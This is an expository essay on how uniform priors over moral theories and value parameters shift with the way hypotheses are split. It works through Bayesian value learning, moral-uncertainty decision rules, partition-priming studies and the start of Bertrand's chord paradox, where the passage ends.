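# How uniform priors over values depend on the way value hypotheses are divided

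## What a uniform prior over values is

An agent that does not know what is valuable, or what some person wants, can start with a uniform prior over values. It lists the candidate answers and gives each the same probability. Philosophers encounter the idea when they study how to act while unsure which moral theory is correct, and computer scientists when they build systems that infer a person's goals from behaviour. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that people, institutions and artificial agents are often uncertain about their own values.

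A uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because someone has to decide what to list as one candidate and what to list as two. A different list gives different probabilities, sometimes different enough to change what the agent does. This worry is at least as old as the mathematician Lagrange, whose remark on it opens van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference*. Lagrange said that to estimate a probability, we divide the number of favourable cases by the number of possible ones, and that the only difficulty lies in enumerating the cases.

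### Credences and evidence

A value hypothesis is a possible answer to what is valuable or what someone wants. It can be a whole moral theory or a specific weight for fairness relative to total welfare. An agent's credence in a hypothesis is how strongly the agent believes it, from 0 to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the usual requirements for credences over a partition, which is a set of possibilities that exclude one another and together cover everything. The credences in these possibilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. This last requirement, additivity, matters most here. An agent that gives 0.1 to each of three versions of utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) must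 give 0.3 to the claim that some version of utilitarianism is right.

The credences an agent holds before a piece of evidence arrives are its prior. Bayes' rule turns them into new ones:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior credence in hypothesis H, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new credences sum to 1. Suppose a household robot assigns credence 0.5 to "she prefers tea" and 0.5 to "she prefers coffee", and expects her to make her preferred drink on 80% of mornings. If she makes tea one morning, the robot's credence that she prefers tea rises to 0.8. If that credence had started at 0.2, it would have risen only to 0.5.

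Bayes' rule does not determine which prior the robot should have started with. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that satisfies the requirements above. Objective Bayesians also want a prior to be free from bias, and many of them take that to mean spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

### An agent that learns what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent for which the prior over values does practical work. Dewey worried that a very capable agent built to maximize rewards would often work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed a "value learner" instead. This agent can learn and maximize a utility function that it does not know at the outset, so long as its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. (A utility function gives a number to each way things might go, with higher numbers for better outcomes.) Stripped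 down to a single choice with known consequences, the agent scores each action a like this:

value of a = P(U₁) × U₁(a) + P(U₂) × U₂(a) + … + P(Uₙ) × Uₙ(a)

It then takes the action with the highest score. The score is an expected value, an average over the candidate utility functions weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. This average only makes sense if the candidates share a common scale, which is contested when they are moral theories. The example below assumes a common scale.

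Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that averaging over candidates in this way is equivalent to maximizing a single function, the probability-weighted sum of the candidates. The agent's credences are therefore both its beliefs about values and the weights in the goal it pursues. Unlike a bad prior about the weather, a bad prior about values gives the agent a bad goal, at least until enough evidence comes in.

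In machine learning the candidates are usually reward functions. A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. In an online shop example from *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), the state includes what is in the customer's cart, the action is the product the shop suggests next, and the reward is the profit. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy by collecting rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper begins by characterizing all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There is always more than one, because a function that gives zero everywhere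 makes every policy optimal, and doubling all the rewards never changes which policy is best.

Behaviour alone is therefore consistent with many candidates, and the Bayesian version of the method uses a prior to weight them. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, has a typical set-up. The observer assumes that the probability of an expert picking an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. The observer then multiplies these probabilities along the observed sequence of actions and applies Bayes' rule. The paper assumes a uniform prior over reward functions throughout.

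### The principle of indifference

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, named the rule behind that assumption the principle of indifference. Under this rule, alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one of them. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, states it for a partition into n possibilities, where a rational agent with no relevant evidence about which is true gives each a credence of 1/n.

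The rule appeals to people because it rests on what Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, considers a near-truism, that you should not prefer one possibility to another without a reason. Norton accepts this and blames the paradoxes on the further step of turning equal treatment into equal *probabilities*. The rule is perhaps even more appealing when applied to values. An engineer who gives one moral theory a probability of 0.6 and its rival 0.1 has to justify the difference, whereas equal probabilities seem to avoid taking sides.

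Williamson (2018) gives a more formal defence in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, arguing that equal credences minimize the worst-case expected loss. In a simplified version of the argument, the penalty for a set of credences is the negative logarithm of the credence placed on the truth. With two hypotheses at 0.5 each, the penalty is about 0.69 whichever is true. With 0.9 and 0.1, it is 2.30 if the less favoured hypothesis is true. In general, any unequal assignment over n hypotheses puts some hypothesis below 1/n, and if that hypothesis is true, the penalty is higher than it would have been with equal credences.

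The argument takes the list of hypotheses as given, though. Williamson applies it to the most fine-grained possibilities that the agent can entertain or express, and requires the scoring to treat them symmetrically. The same reasoning therefore assigns each hypothesis 1/2 if the agent's vocabulary contains two and 1/3 if it contains three, but it does not determine which vocabulary a designer should supply.

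A uniform prior over n hypotheses gives each a credence of 1/n, so a family that contains m of them gets a total of m/n. Suppose a list of ten moral theories includes six forms of consequentialism, the family of views on which only outcomes matter. Consequentialism then starts at 0.6. Splitting each of the six forms in two raises its starting credence to 12/16, or 0.75, though nobody has offered an argument for it.

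### A promise kept or broken

An agent has made a promise, and breaking it would do somewhat more good than keeping it. The agent considers two families of moral theory, one based on duty (D) and one utilitarian (U). Under D, keeping the promise is worth 1 and breaking it 0. Under U, keeping it is worth 0 and breaking it 0.8.

With a credence of one half in each, keeping the promise scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Breaking it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent keeps its promise.

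A philosopher on the design team notices that U has two versions. U₁ measures welfare by pleasure, and U₂ measures it by satisfied preferences. Both versions score keeping this promise at 0 and breaking it at 0.8. The team now lists three hypotheses and gives each a probability of one third. Keeping the promise then scores 0.33, and breaking it scores 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53, so the agent breaks its promise even though nobody has learned anything new about promises.

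With these values, the agent keeps the promise only if its credence in D is above 4/9 (about 0.44). It keeps the promise when D has a credence of one half, but breaks it when splitting U in two lowers that credence to one third. If D is also split in two, its credence returns to one half and the agent keeps the promise. With two versions of D and three of U, the agent breaks it, because keeping it has an expected value of 0.40 and breaking it has an expected value of 0.48.

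When the team noticed the two versions of U, they could have *divided* U's existing credence, giving 1/4 to U₁ and 1/4 to U₂ and leaving D at 1/2. Instead, they *recounted* by discarding the old credences and applying the principle of indifference afresh to the longer list, which lowered D's credence to 1/3.

| Hypotheses | How the agent sets credences | D | U family | Keep | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
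| D, U | Indifference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D, U₁, U₂ | Divides U's half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D, U₁, U₂ | Recounts | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| D₁, D₂, U₁, U₂ | Recounts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

For an agent that already has credences, additivity favours dividing its credence in U between the two versions. If it gave 1/2 to U, and U is equivalent to "U₁ or U₂", then its credences in the two versions must add up to 1/2, unless noticing the distinction is itself evidence about U. The agent therefore can't start over and spread its credence equally across the longer list. Additivity doesn't tell a designer which list to use when first setting credences, because an agent that starts with the three-item list has no earlier credence in U to preserve. Two designers can each apply the principle once, correctly, and build agents that act differently.

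Evidence does not remove the difference either, although it can lead both agents to the same choice. Suppose both agents observe something twice as probable under D as under either version of U. The agent that began with a probability of 1/2 on D moves to 2/3, and the one that began with 1/3 moves to 1/2. Both now keep the promise, but their odds on D still differ by the original factor of two. That factor stays the same as long as the agents see the same evidence and U₁ and U₂ predict it equally well.

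### Duplicates, near-duplicates and real disagreements

How much any of this should bother anyone depends on what the extra entries are.

Two value hypotheses are clones if they give every option the same value and every observation the same probability. If they don't differ in any other way either, they are one hypothesis under two names. Both can then be true together, so the list containing them is not a partition and the principle of indifference doesn't apply to it. The harder case is a pair of clones that exclude each other but differ only in ways that don't affect the agent's problem. For example, one theory might hold that welfare matters because God commands it, and another that it matters because reason requires it, while both agree on the worth of every act. Each has a fair claim to its own place in the partition, but counting them separately gives their shared recommendations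 twice the weight of a single hypothesis.

Near-duplicates distort the result almost as much as exact duplicates and are harder to detect. If U₂ assigns breaking the promise a value of 0.79 instead of 0.8, breaking it still scores 0.53. A check that deletes only exact copies would leave this list unchanged.

Some versions truly disagree. Suppose U₂ counts the damage that a broken promise does to trust, so that keeping it is worth 0.6 and breaking it 0.2. Recounting now gives 0.53 for keeping and 0.33 for breaking, the reverse of the clone case. Dividing gives 0.65 and 0.25, where the unsplit list gave 0.50 and 0.40. So dividing holds the *family's* credence fixed but can change the value of each action. It should do so here, because half of the agent's credence in U turns out to belong to a theory that favours keeping promises. Removing U₂ from the list as a mere variant would discard a real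 possibility about what matters.

### Which list to count

Keynes described the splitting problem a century ago, using countries instead of moral theories. Suppose someone knows nothing about the size or population of any country and is asked where a certain man lives. To that person, he is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same rule, he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the first two judgments together make the British Isles twice as likely as France. Keynes thought it implausible that the number of names we know for the parts of a place could be evidence about who lives there. The number of names philosophers have for kinds of utilitarianism seems no better as evidence for utilitarianism.

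To repair the rule, Keynes restricted it to indivisible alternatives, meaning ones that we do not know how to split into further, incompatible alternatives of the same form. Under that restriction, the design team's original assignment of one half to each family was unjustified once the team knew that U had versions. If both families divide into a known, finite number of indivisible parts, and the evidence does not distinguish those parts, the team can apply the rule by counting them. Keynes conceded that often no finite number of splits produces indivisible parts.

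Norton doubts that the finest division deserves special authority even where one exists. When two coins are tossed, "one head" should get a probability of 1/2, because it covers two of the four arrangements and the physics of tossing makes all four equally probable. Dividing the outcomes into no heads, one head and two heads would suggest 1/3 for each. But if the coins are lying in a collector's display case, the collector may well have turned one each way on purpose, so counting arrangements is of very little help in assigning probabilities. Moral theories seem more like the coins in the case, because nobody knows of any process that picked the correct one at random from a list, fine or coarse. The finest list may not even exist. A weight on fairness that can take any value between 0 and 1 has no smallest parts to count, and philosophers disagree about where one moral theory stops and the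 next begins.

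## Splitting and merging moral theories

In the promise case, splitting utilitarianism into two versions changed what the agent did because the design team reapplied the uniform prior, which raised the family's total credence from one half to two thirds. A more careful team would divide the original half between the two versions. That prevents the problem for some decision rules, but under at least one popular rule, splitting a family of theories can reverse the choice even when the family's total credence stays the same.

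### Three decision rules

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how a rational and morally conscientious person should choose when several moral theories might be right. They use an option's *choiceworthiness* according to a theory to mean the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct.

Under *My Favourite Theory*, the agent does what is permissible according to the single theory in which it has the most credence. Under *My Favourite Option*, it picks the option most likely to be permissible, which is the one where its credences in the theories that permit it add up to the highest total. Under *Maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, the calculation used in the promise case, it picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness.

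A paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, has a small example that pulls the rules apart.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Theory 2 (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

Both "favourite" rules select A, because A is best according to Theory 1, which is slightly more probable. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects B, which is nearly best according to both theories and has no risk of disaster.

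That result favors the expected-value rule only if the 10s in the two columns are the same size. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that moral theories typically don't specify how their values compare with those of other theories. My Favourite Theory needs no such comparison. Gustafsson also thinks it matches the behavior of many people, who call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

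### How a favourite loses its place

MacAskill and colleagues raise the problem of theory-individuation against My Favourite Theory. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten, or refrain. She has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing and 60% in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires it. She has more credence in utilitarianism, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill the one.

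Sophie then learns that the utilitarian theory she had in mind covers two slightly different theories, and she has 30% credence in each. Non-consequentialism, still at 40%, is now the single theory in which she has the most credence, so the rule selects refraining. Yet she divided her credence as additivity requires, and she is still 60% confident that the killing is permissible.

More generally, suppose a family has total credence F, spread evenly over n versions, and an undivided rival has credence r. Each version has credence F/n, so the rival becomes the favourite when n is greater than F/r. In Sophie's case F/r is 1.5, so two versions are enough. If the family has 98% credence and the rival has 2%, each version still has more credence than the rival when there are 48 versions, the same credence when there are 49, and less when there are 50.

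Splitting a family of theories into more versions therefore has opposite effects under the two procedures. The family gains credence when a team recounts the theories and gives each an equal share, but it no longer determines Sophie's choice when she divides its existing credence among the versions and then follows the theory she finds most likely.

A uniform prior creates a problem for this rule, because every theory on the list ties for first place. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, break ties based on the agent's history. The agent may not follow a tied theory that it has violated more recently than the others. Without some such clause, a person split evenly between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, acting permissibly each day according to one of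 the tied theories. But with a uniform prior over two theories that keep conflicting, the clause means that the agent goes on following whichever theory it happened to follow first.

### When two theories count as one

Gustafsson and Torpman answer the individuation problem by counting two theories as one if and only if the agent is sure it will never face a choice where the theories differ on what it should do.

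This criterion handles one kind of clone. The theory that welfare matters because God commands it and the theory that it matters because reason requires it agree about every act, so the criterion merges them. It also merges Sophie's two utilitarianisms, but only if she is certain that they will never disagree about a choice she faces. If she thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they will, they remain two theories and she refrains from killing.

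MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one distributed equally. Tracy is almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions, which all favour the equal distribution here but differ in some rare cases. She has the remaining 2% in utilitarianism. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, the 98 versions are separate theories. Utilitarianism, at 2%, is therefore Tracy's favourite theory, and she must choose the unequal distribution even though she has 98% credence in theories that favour the equal one.

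The same problem arises for a more ordinary person. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes someone with 99% credence in some form of commonsense morality and 1% in classical utilitarianism. Commonsense morality leaves open how wrong it is to break a promise, for example, and whether obligations to one's children are twice or five times as strong as those to strangers. Each combination of answers is a different theory, and none gets as much as 1% credence. Classical utilitarianism, as Tarsney describes it, is fully specified, so it keeps its whole 1%. If this person follows the single most probable theory, they should always act as a utilitarian, even where every commonsense view under consideration condemns the act.

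Gustafsson replies to the prioritarian case with a dilemma. The objection may rely on the thought that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right. This is My Favourite Option, which Gustafsson rejects because it can lead an agent through a cycle of trades that leaves the agent worse off (a "value pump"). Or the objection may rely on the intuition that the 98 versions belong together. In that case, there is a privileged way of individuating theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

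Gustafsson considers two replies a critic might make. The critic might claim only that an agent shouldn't live by a theory in which they have minuscule credence. Gustafsson answers that this is a weaker form of My Favourite Option and also leads to cycles, much as supermajority voting has rarer versions of the paradoxes of majority voting. The critic might instead object that the rule is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact curve in prioritarianism. Gustafsson answers that arbitrariness is a defect in a theory, so the bias may be justified.

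The answer about arbitrariness seems the weakest of these. If the free parameter in prioritarianism is a reason to doubt it, Tracy should already have taken that into account in arriving at 98%. Demoting prioritarianism again because of how that 98% is divided counts the same defect twice. The dilemma has more force, but adopting the privileged individuation only helps once someone has found it. Someone can have the intuition that 98 prioritarian curves belong together without knowing whether prioritarianism and utilitarianism belong together too, and Tracy's choice depends on questions like that.

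### Grouping theories that share a scale

Tarsney formulates a less fragile version of the rule, and MacAskill and colleagues report that Gustafsson took up a similar idea in unpublished work. The agent first groups theories into classes whose members can be compared on a common scale. It then finds the class with the most total credence and maximizes expected choiceworthiness within that class alone. If the commonsense views are all comparable, they form a class with up to 99% credence, and utilitarianism, with 1%, no longer determines the agent's choice by itself.

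So individuation now depends on comparability, and similar theories aren't always comparable. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with prioritarianism and utilitarianism. Suppose a drug gives Annie nine more years of life, and that prioritarian value is the square root of her lifetime wellbeing, counted in years. If she is 16, the drug adds 9 units of utilitarian value and √25 − √16 = 1 unit of prioritarian value. If she is 64, it still adds 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units. If we assume the theories agree on the value of saving Annie, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that if Tracy's 98 versions are incomparable with each other in the same way, each is a class of its own and utilitarianism again determines what she should do.

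Grouping can also give a class too much power. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues discuss in connection with a different procedure, Theory 1 only ranks the options and isn't comparable with the others, while Theories 2 and 3 share a scale.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
| 2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Theories 2 and 3 together have 5/9 of the credence, so they are the favourite class. Within this class, the expected scores are 8 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C, so the coarse-grained rule selects C. However, theories with 6/9 of the credence rank A first. Theory 2 ranks C last, but its credence helps make this class the favourite.

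Suppose the agent drops Theory 2 entirely and rescales the rest, giving 4/7 to Theory 1 and 3/7 to Theory 3. Theory 1 becomes the favourite, so losing all confidence in a theory that ranks A first causes the rule to select A. MacAskill and colleagues count this kind of result against a procedure that aggregates comparable theories before weighing them against the rest, and it counts equally against coarse-grained My Favourite Theory.

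### Gustafsson's second thoughts

By 2022 Gustafsson had come to oppose My Favourite Theory. The new argument concerns an agent who expects to learn something, not how theories are individuated.

You have a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories. You are about to read a new paper with a strong argument for one of them, which will raise your credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. If the argument favours Theory 1, you will then face a choice between going "up", worth 5 according to Theory 1 and 1 according to Theory 2, and going "down", worth 4 according to both. If it favours Theory 2, the two values of going up are swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, you go up in both cases, because up is best according to the theory you then find more probable.

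If Theory 1 is true, then before you read the paper there is a 0.6 chance that its argument will favour Theory 1, so the plan's expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Going down in both cases would be worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if Theory 2 is true. Following the rule therefore commits you to a plan that is worse according to every theory you take seriously. You can calculate this without comparing one theory's units with another's.

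My Favourite Option has the same problem, as do rules that rescale each theory's stakes to a standard size within each choice. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps its exchange rates between theories fixed. Gustafsson still thinks those rates are arbitrary, but reluctantly concludes that maximizing expected choiceworthiness might be the best rule available.

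### What addition protects

The expected-value rule is also much safer against splitting. Suppose a theory with credence c splits into two versions with credences c₁ and c₂, where c₁ + c₂ = c, and both versions give an option the same value v. Together they contribute c₁ × v + c₂ × v to the option's score, which equals the c × v that the original theory contributed. My Favourite Option is safe in the same way, since Sophie's 0.6 for killing becomes 0.3 + 0.3. Both rules add credences, whereas My Favourite Theory looks for the largest single credence, which depends on how the theories are divided.

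Gustafsson's paper, though mainly about another question, reveals a gap in this protection. Suppose that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale. Then two versions of utilitarianism can agree on every ranking and every ratio of stakes, even though everything matters three times as much on one as on the other. Gustafsson calls the scaled-up version an *amplified* variant and points out that the standard arguments for utilitarianism don't support one amplitude over another. Any division of credence between the two versions looks arbitrary.

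In the promise case, when duty and utilitarianism each had half the credence, keeping the promise scored 0.5 and breaking it scored 0.4. If utilitarianism's half is split equally between the original version, which values breaking the promise at 0.8, and a version on which everything matters three times as much, breaking the promise scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.8, and the agent breaks it. Utilitarianism's total credence hasn't changed. By Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, the two versions are the same theory, because they always agree about what to do. If everything mattered only a third as much on the second version as on the original, breaking the promise would instead score about 0.27.

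A more basic limit is that the addition argument starts from credences somebody has already assigned. Apart from arguing briefly that people should be reasonably unsure, MacAskill and colleagues leave aside the question of what credences to have in moral theories. They also let a "theory" be only partly specified, or even a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. This is convenient for studying decision rules, but it leaves the user to draw up the list of theories. If Sophie had no credences and spread them evenly, she would give non-consequentialism 1/2 on a two-item list and 1/3 on a three-item list. My Favourite Option would then produce a tie with the first list and clearly favour killing with the second.

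### Seats, shares and bargains

Some proposals treat moral theories more like parties to be represented in a decision than like rival hypotheses. The best known is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *moral parliament*, developed with Toby Ord. The agent imagines that each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and that the delegates negotiate and vote on what to do.

Proportional seats protect a family of theories from the effects of being split only if the voting procedure lets its members combine. In a chamber of 100 seats with Sophie's original credences, there are 40 non-consequentialists and 60 utilitarians. After the split, the utilitarians form two delegations of 30. If delegates vote on one motion at a time, the two utilitarian delegations vote together on the killing and win by 60 to 40, as before. But if each delegation puts forward its own motion, the two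 utilitarian motions differ in some detail, and the largest vote wins, then non-consequentialism wins with 40 votes, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

Giving each *theory* the same number of seats is worse. Utilitarians start with half the seats, and merely distinguishing two kinds of utilitarianism raises their share to two thirds. This allocation is again a uniform prior, so m of the n theories together get m/n of the seats.

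Bargaining models show the same contrast. The Happier Lives Institute paper describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. It defends a "property rights" approach, which models each theory as an agent that owns a share of the donor's money proportional to the donor's credence in it. The agents can trade, but here they would gain nothing from trading, so 60% of the money goes to global health charities and 40% to helping future generations.

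A related theory, which Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examined and tentatively rejected, uses the Nash bargaining solution from economics. In a simple version, where each side's value rises in step with its share and each would get nothing without an agreement, the donor picks the percentage h for health that maximizes

h^a × (100 − h)^b

where a and b are the bargaining weights of the two theories. The maximum is at h = 100 × a/(a + b). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that gives 60% to health. If the future-oriented theory splits into two versions that want the same thing, each brings a factor of (100 − h) raised to the power 0.2. The two factors multiply back to the power 0.4, and health still gets 60%.

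If each theory has a weight of 1 regardless of credence, the future-oriented side's exponent goes from 1 to 2 instead.

| How the donor weights theories | Health's share before the split | Health's share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Property shares by credence | 60% | 60% |
| Bargaining weights by credence | 60% | 60% |
| Equal property shares per theory | 50% | 33% |
| Equal bargaining weights per theory | 50% | 33% |

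### Giving each theory an equal say

When theories have no common unit, an agent can impose one through normalization, which rescales each theory's scores to a standard size. Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good, and its worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the *variance*, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that this gives theories an "equal say".

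Here, two theories have an "equal say" if they would have the same influence *at the same credence*. The agent still multiplies each theory's normalized scores by its credence, so dividing a theory's credence among exact copies doesn't change its total influence. Two copies at 0.3 each have the same effect as one theory at 0.6.

Splitting a theory does bring influence when more is at stake on some versions than on others. MacAskill and colleagues mention two forms of utilitarianism that value human welfare identically, but only one counts animals. The two are comparable because a human life matters equally on both. Suppose a factory farm would benefit people by 1 unit and harm animals by 10. Allowing the farm is then better by 1 on the human-only view, while forbidding it is better by 9 on the inclusive view. Allowing it is also better on a rights-based theory, which is not comparable with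 either view. Suppose the credences are 0.3 for the rights-based theory, 0.3 for the human-only view and 0.4 for the inclusive view.

If the agent normalizes all three theories separately, each theory's preferred option scores +1 and the other −1. Allowing the farm scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 and forbidding it scores −0.2, so the agent allows it. Normalization has made the human-only view's stake of 1 the same size as the inclusive view's stake of 9.

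MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend normalizing a set of comparable theories as a single unit, which preserves the ratio between their stakes. Measured from each theory's own average, the human-only scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the inclusive scores are −4.5 and 4.5. The variance of these four numbers is 10.25, so the agent divides them by its square root, about 3.2. Allowing the farm now gets

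0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 1.41 ≈ −0.22

and forbidding it gets 0.22. The agent forbids the farm. Anyone who wanted to protect a low-stakes view would do well to argue that it isn't comparable with its high-stakes relatives, and so deserves a scale of its own.

Even the joint method can give results that depend on how theories are split. The calculation above counted the two utilitarian views equally when it pooled their scores. If the human-only view is split into two clones, each with a credence of 0.15, and all three views count equally, the pooled variance falls to about 6.9. The whole class then gets a larger multiplier, and the score for forbidding the farm rises from 0.22 to 0.33. Oddly, duplicating the view that favours the farm strengthens the case against it. Weighting each theory's scores in the pool by its credence removes the effect.

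The way *options* are listed can also shift the balance between theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory scores four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both variances are 54. Listing the last option twice changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, which shifts about 6% of relative influence towards the first theory. They fix this with a *measure*, which gives each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If an option of size 1/4 is split in two, each new option has size 1/8, and the variances stay at 54.

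Gustafsson finds this remedy ad hoc. It also doesn't help when a true duplicate becomes available alongside the original, instead of the original dividing into parts. MacAskill and colleagues say they can't see how a measure would solve My Favourite Theory's own individuation problem. Their doubt is understandable, because credence is already a measure on theories and already adds up across versions, but My Favourite Theory follows the single version with the most credence and ignores the total.

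Tarsney doubts that giving moral theories equal say has a definite meaning. One could equalize the range, the variance, the average deviation or the gap between the mean and the maximum, and could measure any of these over the options at hand, all conceivable options or all the choices of a lifetime. Tarsney compares this range of possibilities to the paradoxes of the principle of indifference, where several equally natural ways of treating cases alike give different answers.

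One of Tarsney's examples shows how an option nobody would take can determine the choice between two others. Two theories have equal credence, and there are ten options. Theory 1 scores the first at 100 and the second at 95, while Theory 2 reverses those scores. Every other option scores 0 on both theories, except that the tenth scores −10,000 on Theory 1. Because of that score, equalizing the variances shrinks Theory 1's other differences so much that its 5-point difference in favor of the first option counts for about 1/77 as much as Theory 2's 5-point difference in favor of the second. The agent must therefore choose the second option.

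### What people report when they see a list

All these rules need credences. One way to get them is to ask people, but psychologists have found that people's answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities.

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked about the same event in two ways. In one version, they asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and an even split gives Sunday 1/2. In the other, they asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind and suggests 1/7. People's judgments leaned towards the equal share for whichever division the wording suggested.

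In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a setting closer to a survey of moral views, the common practice in which an analyst specifies a set of events and asks someone for the probability of each. The reported probabilities were systematically biased towards a uniform distribution over the events specified. Fox and Clemen think people typically start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know.

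The effect has held up reasonably well. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated Fox and Rottenstreich's work in a preregistered experiment with 603 Americans recruited online. They called the replication mostly successful. It supported the original findings in scenarios from Studies 1a, 1b and 3, but with weaker effects. FORRT's entry for *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's answers also depended on the partition when they gave lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number.

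A simple model helps to show what this could do to a survey about ethics. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* represents a stated probability as a combination of the person's underlying support for an event and an equal-shares term. With n items on the list:

stated probability = w × support + (1 − w) × 1/n

Here w is the weight on what the person actually thinks. Suppose, for illustration, that w is 0.5 and that a respondent's underlying support in the promise case is 0.4 for the duty-based theory and 0.6 for utilitarianism. If the survey shows these two theories, the person reports 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 for duty. If it instead shows duty and two versions of utilitarianism, each with underlying support of 0.3, the person reports about 0.37 for duty and 0.32 for each version.

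An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness keeps the promise only if its credence in duty is above 4/9, or about 0.44. It therefore keeps the promise after the two-item survey and breaks it after the three-item one. An agent that follows My Favourite Theory breaks the promise after the two-item survey, because utilitarianism is its favourite at 0.55, and keeps it after the three-item one, because duty is then its favourite. So a survey designer can't predict which way a longer list will change the decision without knowing which rule the agent will apply to the answers.

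Under the model, a designer can estimate w, the weight on equal shares, by giving the short list to one random group of respondents and the long list to another. In the example, duty's average falls by 0.083 between the lists, while its equal share falls by 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.167. Dividing the first drop by the second gives a w of 0.5, and solving for the underlying support recovers 0.4. This only works if w is the same for both lists and if seeing two versions of utilitarianism doesn't give respondents a real reason to think differently about it. A version that counts the damage broken promises do to trust might give them such a reason.

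For the weather, a researcher could also compare people's reports with how often Sunday was the hottest day. Tarsney points out that we have no comparable way to check how reliable anyone's moral judgments are. A survey can show that two lists of moral theories produce different credences, but not which credences are closer to the truth.

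## Continuous value parameters and Bertrand's paradox

A design team that is unsure about moral theories can list and count them. But many questions about value have a continuous range of possible answers, such as how many hours of company someone would give up for an hour of quiet, or how much an elephant's suffering matters compared with a person's. A uniform prior over such a range gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. Length depends on the parametrization, the quantity used to label the possibilities, so two people who agree on every possibility can label them differently and end up with different "uniform" priors. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand demonstrated this problem in 1889 with a puzzle about circles.

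### Chords and cubes

An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. A chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another, is drawn at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

You could fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The chord is then longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference. If every point on the circumference is equally likely, the answer is 1/3. You could instead use the chord's distance from the centre. The chord is longer than a side if that distance is less than half the radius, so if every distance is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. Or you could use the chord's midpoint. Chords longer than a side have midpoints inside a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so if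 every midpoint is equally likely, the answer is 1/4.

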